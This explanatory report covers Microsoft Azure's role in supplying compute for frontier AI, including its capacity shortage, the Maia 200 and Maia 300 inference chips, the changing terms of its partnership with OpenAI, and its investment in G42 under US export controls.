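# Microsoft Azure as a supplier of computing power for frontier AI: OpenAI, G42 and the Maia chips

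## What does Azure supply to AI developers, and what are Microsoft's Maia chips for?

Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business. It rents out the processing power, or compute, of machines in data centers that Microsoft owns or leases. Much of this is general-purpose computing for company software and websites. AI developers rent accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, in groups of thousands connected by fast networks. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Azure also sells the use of finished models, including those of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Customers of that service pay for the model's output and don't deal with the chips.

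AI developers need computing power to train models and to run them. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, and for a large model it occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs continue for as long as people use the model and rise with every new user. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs so much computing power for both that few developers can house the machines themselves. For years, Azure was OpenAI's only cloud provider.

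The US government restricts exports of the fastest accelerators because it regards them as militarily useful. Since October 2022, companies have needed an export licence (government permission to send controlled goods to a given country or buyer) to ship them to China. A year later the government extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The rule also applies to cloud providers equipping their own data centers abroad, so Microsoft needed licences for the Nvidia chips it took to the United Arab Emirates.

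### Azure's size and its shortage of capacity

Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the quarter ending in September 2026, 48% more than a year earlier, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). This was the first quarterly revenue figure Microsoft had published for Azure, which accounted for 36% of the company's total revenue. Microsoft's capital spending, most of which now goes to data centers and their equipment, reached $45.2 billion in the same quarter, more than Azure's revenue but less than the $50 billion or more that Microsoft had forecast in July.

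Even so, Microsoft has been short of capacity for at least a year. In autumn 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand exceeded supply, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. She expected the shortage to last through the financial year ending in June 2026. Converge Digest reported that she also confirmed scarce compute was going first to Microsoft 365 Copilot (the AI assistant in the company's office software), the programming platform GitHub and security products. Outside developers who rent from Azure are therefore competing with Microsoft's own products for chips.

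In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had restricted new cloud subscriptions in some important American and European regions and that part of the business had gone to competitors, according to 李 in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*. Bloomberg put Microsoft's data center capacity at about 12 gigawatts and its planned capacity for 2032 at more than 38. *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032* (Holloway, 2026) gives the same target, also from Bloomberg. Data center capacity is measured in electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

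Bloomberg's details came from unnamed people. Microsoft's own statements support the shortage but not the lost customers or the 2032 target, though they make the target look attainable. Microsoft told investors that it had added nearly a gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025, and it reported another gigawatt for the first quarter of 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows the company, noted one more for the second quarter. Adding four gigawatts a year from September 2026 to the end of 2032 would raise capacity from 12 gigawatts to about 37, so the plan amounts to keeping up the present pace for six years.

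A lack of electricity may prevent this in some places. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a planned British data center, billed as the country's largest, over doubts about its power supply (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Microsoft also caused some of the shortage itself by pausing some data center projects in early 2025, because Hood worried about building too much. 李 writes that several executives later regretted the decision.

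Only about 2 of the 12 gigawatts feed AI chips at present. By 2032 the share should reach roughly a third, or 12 to 13 gigawatts. The rest will power general-purpose processors. AI adds to the demand for those too, because an AI agent that writes a program also needs an ordinary computer to run it on. These figures exclude the compute that Microsoft rents from specialist providers such as CoreWeave. They also don't show how much of Azure's capacity goes to Microsoft's own products and how much to OpenAI and other large customers. Directions on Microsoft got no new figure for that split from the company in July.

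### From Maia 100 to Maia 200

Azure gets most of its accelerators from Nvidia and some from AMD, a competitor. Maia is Microsoft's effort to design some of these chips itself, as Google does with its TPUs and Amazon with Trainium. Microsoft presented the first Maia chip, the Maia 100, at its Ignite conference in November 2023. According to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*, Microsoft meant the Maia 100 to run Copilot and OpenAI's models on Azure and also to train models. Even then, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected most of Microsoft's AI infrastructure to stay on Nvidia's GPUs in the medium term.

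Maia 200, which Microsoft announced in January 2026, has a narrower purpose. In *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, Dighe and Levin (2026), who run chip and system engineering at Microsoft, call it the company's first chip and system optimised specifically for inference. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer process. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement, it has 216 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and delivers 7 terabytes (TB) of data a second. At 4-bit precision, the chip performs over 10 petaFLOPS (ten million billion operations a second) within a power budget of 750 watts.

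At four-bit precision, each number is stored in four binary digits, so it can have only 16 different values. This is crude, but Dighe and Levin say that models keep robust accuracy in inference with such formats, and small numbers are quick to move and take little computation to multiply. The chip's design relies heavily on this. It computes eight times as fast at 4 bits as in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, in which it reaches about 1.3 petaFLOPS.

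Large models need several chips at once, so the network matters almost as much as the chip. Each tray holds four Maia 200 chips, wired directly to one another. Standard Ethernet switches, which many manufacturers sell, connect the trays into clusters of up to 6,144 chips. Much other AI hardware uses proprietary links for the fastest connections, but Microsoft chose Ethernet to save money and avoid depending on one vendor's network.

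The first Maia 200 chips went into a data center near Des Moines, Iowa, and the next into one near Phoenix, Arizona. By October 2026, Microsoft also had them in Europe and Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). The chips run OpenAI's models (GPT-5.2 at launch), Microsoft's MAI models and leading open-source models. Part of Microsoft 365 Copilot also depends on them.

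### Why memory speed limits inference

Dighe and Levin say that data movement often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and give it 100 billion parameters of 4 bits each. Four bits are half a byte, so the model occupies 50 GB. For each new token the chip has to bring all 50 GB from memory to its arithmetic units, and on Maia 200 this takes

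50 GB ÷ 7,000 GB per second ≈ 7 milliseconds.

Each parameter then takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 200 billion operations, and at 10 petaFLOPS they take

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10¹⁶ per second = 0.02 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. One user gets at most about 140 tokens a second, and a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed would not raise that limit.

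The remedy is to serve many requests together. After the chip reads a parameter from memory, it can apply it to the next token of every waiting conversation before reading another. Reading all the parameters still takes 7 milliseconds, and each conversation adds 0.02 milliseconds of arithmetic, so in principle about 350 conversations can share one pass through the model before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading.

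In practice the limit comes sooner, because each conversation adds its own data. The model stores intermediate results for all the text so far (the KV cache) and rereads them for every new token. The parameters take up 50 GB of Maia 200's memory, leaving 166 GB, or a little under half a gigabyte for each of 350 conversations. If the conversations fill that space, the chip must read all 216 GB at every step, which takes 31 milliseconds. Each user then gets about 32 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 11,000 in total. That is about 80 times its output for a single user, but memory is again the constraint, and the arithmetic units work less than a quarter of the time. Longer conversations make this worse because fewer of them fit in memory.

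Reading the user's prompt is a different kind of work. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its words together, and arithmetic usually limits the speed. Maia 200 has to do both kinds of work. At Hot Chips, an industry conference, Microsoft showed benchmarks of matrix multiplication, the core operation of these models. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported results very close to the theoretical maximum in both the memory-limited and arithmetic-limited cases. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, reached 1.65 petaFLOPS, about a sixth of the advertised peak, though the comparison is a little unfair if the test used number formats wider than 4 bits.

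Maia 200 also has 272 megabytes of memory on the processor itself, where access is far quicker than in the stacks outside. This memory could hold only about half a percent of the example's 50 GB, so the chip must still read the parameters from the stacks. But it can hold data in use during a calculation, such as the partial results of a matrix multiplication or an attention step. Programmers, or the software that translates their code, decide exactly which data stay there. Keeping partial results on the chip saves the time and electricity needed to move them to the outer memory and back.

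### Maia 300: the design and the plan

Microsoft announced the next chip, Maia 300, on October 12, 2026, and will deploy it from 2027. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a processor with four computing chiplets, small chips that work together in one package, made with TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Eight memory modules with 288 GB in total surround them, and other chiplets manage power and the data traffic in and out. The computing chiplets keep data in their internal memory when they can and otherwise use the nearest memory module, because moving data across the package takes time.

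Maia 300 has 288 GB of memory, the same as Nvidia's flagship chip, Rubin, but about 20% less memory bandwidth. By the reasoning of the worked example, Rubin should produce tokens about 25% faster when memory speed is the limit, so Microsoft has to justify using its own chip on cost and electricity use.

Each rack, a cabinet of servers, will hold 96 chips, twice as many as a Maia 200 rack. Microsoft expects each new rack to deliver about seven times the output of a Maia 200 rack, which implies about three and a half times as much per chip. A "superpod" connects 128 racks, or 12,288 chips, over Ethernet.

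Microsoft plans to deploy potentially more than a million Maia 300 chips in 2027, according to *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Each rack would draw about 167 kilowatts, according to the same report. A million chips would fill about 10,400 racks and draw about 1.7 gigawatts, before cooling and other losses in the building. If Bloomberg's figure of 2 gigawatts for all of Microsoft's present AI chips is right, Maia 300 alone would nearly double that total within a year.

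It may not all arrive in 2027. In August, Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia*, reported that Microsoft was seeking capacity at TSMC for more than 300,000 chips in 2027, enough for about half a gigawatt. Microsoft may have enlarged its order since then, or the million may be an upper bound. Microsoft also describes "multi-gigawatt deployments" starting in 2027, but two gigawatts would take about 1.15 million chips, so it probably means a build-up over more than one year.

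### How far to trust the efficiency claims

Microsoft says Maia 200 gives 30% better performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centers. For Maia 300, it claims 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". It has not named those systems, but Deutscher thinks they are probably Nvidia's.

InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the tokens-per-watt claim. One reason for doubt, based on the figures above, is that the same chip running the same model produced 140 tokens a second for one user and about 11,000 for 350 users, while its power draw would differ by far less. A supplier can therefore pick conditions that suit its chip, so a figure for tokens per megawatt means little without the model, the length of the conversations and the speed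 each user gets.

The 40% also depends on which rival system Microsoft used for comparison. The Express Tribune gives 142 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's GB300 system with 72 GPUs, or about 1.97 kilowatts per GPU, against 1.74 for each Maia 300. If Microsoft compared Maia 300 with GB300, its chip would need to produce only about 23% more tokens than each Nvidia GPU to reach the 40%. That seems quite possible for a chip with a newer manufacturing process, but it wouldn't show how Maia 300 compares with Rubin. For Maia 200, Microsoft has claimed up to 1.7 times the output per watt of leading GPU systems on AI features in Teams and Copilot. Microsoft knows those workloads in detail and can tune for them, so an outside developer's model might gain much less.

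The claims may still be true. Microsoft pays its own electricity bills and would gain little from installing a million inferior chips. The size of the commitment is better evidence of its confidence than the percentages are.

### What Maia leaves to Nvidia

Microsoft plans to make Maia its main hardware for inference in its own products. Developers who train frontier models on Azure will still mostly want Nvidia's GPUs. The Straits Times describes Nvidia's hold on training chips as a near-lock. For large-scale training, Microsoft packs GPUs densely into its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are joined into one system by a dedicated network.

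Maia 200's design explains much of this. In training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then must combine their corrections to the parameters before any can continue, so a slow connection delays them all. Dighe and Levin say that inference needs only moderate coordination, and that Microsoft saved power and money by leaving out the additional network that training would need. The corrections are also often tiny and easily lost in a format with 16 possible values, so training relies on wider formats, in which Maia 200 is slow. Software is another reason. Microsoft supports PyTorch, the most common programming framework for AI, but ServeTheHome notes that low-level code has to fit Maia's design closely for the best performance, and most developers have spent years fitting theirs to Nvidia's.

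Maia chips can also help with training. Microsoft's own model-building team planned to use Maia 200 for synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Writing the text and making the attempts are both inference, and they make up a growing share of the work of building a model. Maia can do this inference while GPUs update the model's parameters.

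ITPro describes the Maia family as a supplement to Nvidia's and AMD's chips. That supplement is valuable to Microsoft, which is short of capacity, because each Copilot request that runs on Maia leaves a GPU free for a paying customer. Having a credible chip of its own should also help Microsoft negotiate prices with Nvidia. But Maia doesn't reduce Microsoft's dependence on TSMC, which also manufactures Nvidia's accelerators. For the million chips of 2027, Microsoft will be competing with Nvidia, its largest supplier, for TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

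## How did OpenAI come to depend on Azure, and how did the exclusivity end?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders believed that better models would need far more compute than donors would pay for. They set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion.

In return, OpenAI made Azure its exclusive cloud provider. It also agreed to license some of its technology to Microsoft, its preferred partner for turning that technology into products. The deal gave OpenAI access to machines it could not have built itself, although much of the money would go back to Microsoft as payment for computing. By meeting OpenAI's needs, Microsoft would learn to build data centers for AI, and it also gained a way to catch up with Google. In a June 2019 email made public in the US antitrust case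 against Google, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, warned that the company was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

At first, Microsoft's exclusivity covered only the supply of compute to OpenAI. It later extended to the sale of OpenAI's models to other companies and the licence that lets Microsoft build them into products such as Copilot. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs that it had built in Azure for OpenAI alone. That September it took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Customers could still send requests to GPT-3 from their own programs through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), but only Microsoft could have the model itself. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft extended the partnership with a further investment, reportedly of $10 billion. Azure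 would now run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services, and no other cloud provider could offer OpenAI's models.

An unusual term in Microsoft's licence, the AGI clause, limited it to technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep investors from controlling AGI, but it also let OpenAI end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that it had achieved it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test as well, which required AGI to be capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. That would have made an early declaration much harder.

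### What the crisis of November 2023 showed about leverage

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud provider, but it had no seat on the board and no say in the decision, which it learned of just before the public did.

Microsoft had more influence over what happened next. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. By November 22 Altman had his position back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

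The offer was credible because Microsoft had both the machines and the licence, so anyone who joined could have continued with the same models on the same clusters. Google or Amazon could have hired the same people and given them accelerators, but the staff would have had to start again without GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Nadella said publicly that week that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

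Compute was probably not the main reason the staff held together, though. Employees were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and a collapse would have ruined the sale. Many were also loyal to Altman. There is no public sign that Microsoft threatened to withhold compute, and doing so would have damaged its own products, which ran on OpenAI's models. The episode is therefore good evidence that a supplier with a licence to its customer's technology can offer jobs to the customer's staff, but weak evidence that it can control the customer by threatening to cut off compute. Microsoft's formal gain was a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

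### From exclusive supplier to first refusal

By 2024 OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was able or willing to build. The exclusivity loosened in four steps:

| Date | Supplying OpenAI's compute | Selling OpenAI's models | Licence to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Azure only | No cloud but Azure | Exclusive to Microsoft, short of AGI |
| June 2024 | Azure, partly on Oracle's machines | No change | No change |
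| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | API on Azure only | No change |
| October 2025 | Any provider | API on Azure only until AGI; other products on any cloud | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI |
| April 2026 | Any provider, with Azure as "primary" | Any cloud, with first release on Azure | Through 2032, non-exclusive |

Under an arrangement made in June 2024, Oracle, an American database and cloud company, supplied data center capacity to run Microsoft's Azure platform, and OpenAI used that capacity through Azure. Azure formally remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but some of OpenAI's work now ran on the hardware of a Microsoft competitor.

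On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI. The same day, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer it each new contract and could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined. Such a right doesn't oblige its holder to take on any contract, and it discourages competitors, who may prepare an offer only to see Microsoft take the contract. But it is of little use to a supplier that doesn't want to build, and Microsoft was pausing data center projects at the time. That year OpenAI signed contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google. Its API remained on Azure, and Microsoft kept its exclusive licence.

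### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI then wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn profits for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft leverage in the negotiations. Microsoft (2025) announced on October 28 that it had received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. On paper, the stake was worth about ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed in total.

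Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future computing contracts. OpenAI could now choose its suppliers freely, but it also committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

Microsoft kept more of its control over sales. OpenAI's API, and any API product it developed with another company, remained exclusive to Azure until AGI. Products without an API could run on any cloud. OpenAI could also sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and it could release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

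The licence now ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI, which the old terms had excluded. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration, so OpenAI could no longer cut Microsoft off by its own decision. If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. It would keep the models, and so would lose much less than under the old terms.

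The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to a size limit, set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

### The conflict over Amazon

Within a week OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and Azure's largest competitor. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI enlarged the AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI also planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). Bloomberg's figure for all the AI chips in Microsoft's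 data centers is also 2 gigawatts.

None of these purchases broke OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, because the right of first refusal was gone. The trouble was over sales, because AWS was to be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. The October terms allowed this if Frontier was a product without an API, and forbade it if Frontier was an API product. Frontier has features of both, since companies buy it as a finished platform but its agents work by sending requests to OpenAI's models, much as they would through the API.

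Amazon and OpenAI relied on a technical distinction between a "stateful" service on AWS, which would keep a memory of earlier work, and the plain API that would stay on Azure, which treats each request separately. Microsoft was not satisfied, and the Financial Times reported in March that the company was considering legal action, but it never went to court. A lawsuit could have taken years to settle what counts as an API product. It would also have put Amazon's investment at risk and so reduced the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

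### The terms since April 27, 2026

The companies ended the dispute by removing the exclusivity. Since April 27, 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others.

Azure still gets some preference. In matching announcements, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) call it OpenAI's primary cloud partner and promise that OpenAI's products will ship on Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, this wording requires both conditions to hold before OpenAI may launch a product elsewhere first. Foley and The Next Web both interpret it as requiring only one, which would make the promise weaker. The companies haven't published the contract, and their announcements don't give the length of Azure's head start. If it is only a few days, few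 customers will choose Azure because of it.

The payments between the companies also changed. Until April, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models, and OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its own revenue. Microsoft has stopped paying. OpenAI will keep paying the same percentage, which press reports have put at 20%, through 2030 or until its payments reach a fixed, undisclosed total, whichever comes first. If its revenue keeps growing quickly, OpenAI could reach that cap early and pay nothing on revenue earned afterward.

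Under the October terms, this revenue share would have ended once the panel verified AGI. It now continues "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the exclusive rights that AGI would also have ended no longer exist. Foley and The Next Web therefore both regard the AGI clause as gone. The clause may still apply to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which under the October agreement last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. The April announcements mention neither those rights nor the panel. Even if the clause does still apply there, a declaration of AGI would no longer affect the income or model access that matter most to Microsoft.

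These terms still appear to be in force as of December 2026. Microsoft's July annual report lists two extensions of the partnership, in October 2025 and April 2026, and coverage of its October 2026 results did not describe a later one.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US financial regulator, shows $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the financial year to June 2026. This was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue and nearly twice the $13 billion it has committed to invest in OpenAI since 2019. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion.

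The payments are rising quickly. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that they reached $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the company's revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. In the previous financial year, no customer had accounted for more than 10% of its revenue.

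The quarterly $10 billion presumably includes more than OpenAI's payments for compute, since the annual figure covers all commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) notes that the breakdown remains unclear. If the revenue share is 20%, Microsoft receives $2 billion of every $10 billion that OpenAI takes from its own customers, separately from any payment for compute. Azure's revenue in the same quarter was $33.2 billion, so OpenAI's compute purchases made up at most 30% of it, and probably less.

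The $10 billion figure also leaves out what Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's technology to other customers, such as a bank that pays for Copilot or uses a GPT model through Azure. Microsoft therefore depends on OpenAI both as a customer and as a source of technology, and the figure measures only the first.

Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported on an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. Two days after the April amendment, Microsoft told investors that its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion. The $24.1 billion is 65% of that, which is close to the analysis's estimate, but the comparison is rough because $24.1 billion is a year's total and $37 billion is a rate at one moment in a fast-growing business.

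OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure should keep it paying Microsoft for years, though the companies haven't published a schedule. At the latest quarter's rate of $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, the commitment would last just over six years. It would last longer if much of that $10 billion is revenue share, which presumably doesn't count towards the purchases, and it would run out sooner if OpenAI's use of Azure keeps growing.

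### Who gained from the end of exclusivity?

The amendment can be read as freeing OpenAI from a constraint, since it can now buy compute wherever capacity is available and sell to companies that already keep their data and software on AWS or Google Cloud. Investors seem to have read it that way at first. The Next Web reported that Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the day of the amendment, while shares of Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose slightly. One day's trading is weak evidence, but customers clearly had one less reason to choose Azure.

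The other reading is that Microsoft shed risk and kept the income. It no longer has to build everything OpenAI asks for, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue even on sales made through Amazon. Nadella had sounded content with this direction in October 2025, when, according to CRN, he told analysts that each time Microsoft turned down some business, he felt better the next day. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, also thinks Microsoft has the advantage, because it can pick the best models from several developers, while OpenAI must now have the best models to attract cloud providers.

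Both readings are partly right, but the second overstates how much risk Microsoft has shed. Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders stood at $625 billion at the end of 2025, and 45% of that, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Microsoft has to prepare for these orders years before OpenAI pays for them. At the end of June 2026, it had signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not yet begun. Most were for data centers, and some would last up to 20 years. Microsoft hasn't said how many of them it needs for OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers for the space, which would be easy during the present shortage but much harder if demand for AI had also fallen.

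Microsoft still owns about 25% of OpenAI, slightly less than in October 2025 because OpenAI has since raised money from other investors. As a shareholder, Microsoft gains from every sale OpenAI makes on a competitor's cloud, so losing exclusivity costs it less than it would cost an ordinary supplier.

Microsoft has meanwhile found other partners. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest competitor, committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, with an option on up to a gigawatt more. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. The deal resembles the 2019 agreement with OpenAI in that part of the investor's money returns as payment for compute, but it is not exclusive, and Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's clouds. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion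 in annual revenue* put Microsoft's gain on its Anthropic stake at $3.2 billion in the quarter to June 2026, almost as much as the $3.4 billion gain on its much older stake in OpenAI.

Azure customers can now choose between Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and by January 2026 more than 1,500 of them had used both, according to Microsoft. Microsoft is also developing its own models, as the October 2025 agreement allows. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) covered its frontier models in June, and *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reported further releases in November. These alternatives give Microsoft something to sell if OpenAI falls behind or raises its prices. They do much less to replace OpenAI as a customer, since Anthropic's whole commitment equals only nine months of OpenAI's payments at the latest rate.

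## Why did Microsoft invest in G42, and on what terms did advanced chips reach the UAE?

Microsoft's investment in G42 resembles its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic because G42 took Microsoft's money and moved work to Azure. But G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which could get advanced accelerators only under an American export licence, and G42's ties to China made the US government wary of granting one. Microsoft therefore had to satisfy the US and UAE governments as well as G42.

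G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company. It runs data centers, develops models such as the Arabic-language Jais, and sells AI services to banks, hospitals, energy companies and the government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Fortune (2023) describes him as the controlling shareholder. Other owners include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

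### Washington's concerns about China

In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies feared G42 would pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. G42's suppliers included Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker under US sanctions. G42 replied that it complied fully with the rules and was already working with Microsoft to replace older infrastructure, some of it Chinese. The following week G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers (Confino, 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*).

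In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, which would have required licences for American exports to the company. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged that G42 had extensive dealings with Chinese military companies, state-owned firms and intelligence services. It named Microsoft among the American suppliers whose technology might end up with G42's Chinese affiliates.

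G42 denied the allegations. It told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. By February 2024 it had reportedly sold its Chinese investments, including a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

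The claim about 2022 is hard to reconcile with the 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund headquartered in Shanghai. G42 launched it that year, according to EnterpriseAM. In July 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over the fund, which still held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both firms, so the holdings stayed within his business empire. Bloomberg also questioned whether the transfer kept to the spirit of a secret agreement that G42 had made with the Biden administration in 2023.

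### The investment and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Azure. The two companies also planned to sell cloud services across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and to support a $1 billion fund for training developers.

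Microsoft had commercial reasons for the deal. Smith has cited the UAE's cheap, plentiful electricity and heavy use of AI. The US government, by contrast, supported the deal because it displaced Huawei, according to Lim (2024) in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*.

The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which despite its name is between Microsoft and G42. The companies drafted it in consultation with the US and UAE governments and with Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Microsoft says the agreement is binding and requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer checks, which establish who is renting the compute.

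The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the deal also lets Microsoft audit how G42 uses its technology. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties for breaches and enforce them through arbitration in London.

The companies have published these headings but not the text, so outsiders can't tell which customers G42 must refuse, how often audits take place or whether either government sees the results. Microsoft also has mixed incentives as an enforcer, because it would be penalising a company it partly owns and depends on for business in the region.

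### From case-by-case licences to a withdrawn cap

Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licences to export advanced chips to the UAE under President Biden. According to press reports in December 2024, one licence covered a site that Microsoft itself operated and required the company to keep out anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely excluded. For most other countries, including the UAE, the rule capped imports at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country through 2027. Large American cloud providers could apply for an exemption from these caps, but could then place no more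 than 7% of their AI compute in any one of those countries.

Smith objected publicly in February, arguing that countries unsure of getting enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. He asked the new Trump administration to keep the rule's security standards but drop its limits on quantity. The argument suited Microsoft, which wanted to sell cloud services in those countries.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The older requirement from 2023 still applied to the UAE. On May 15, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt US-UAE AI campus, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. Under their wider agreement, the UAE was expected to receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of which would go to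 G42, according to press reports. The UAE promised matching investments in American data centers.

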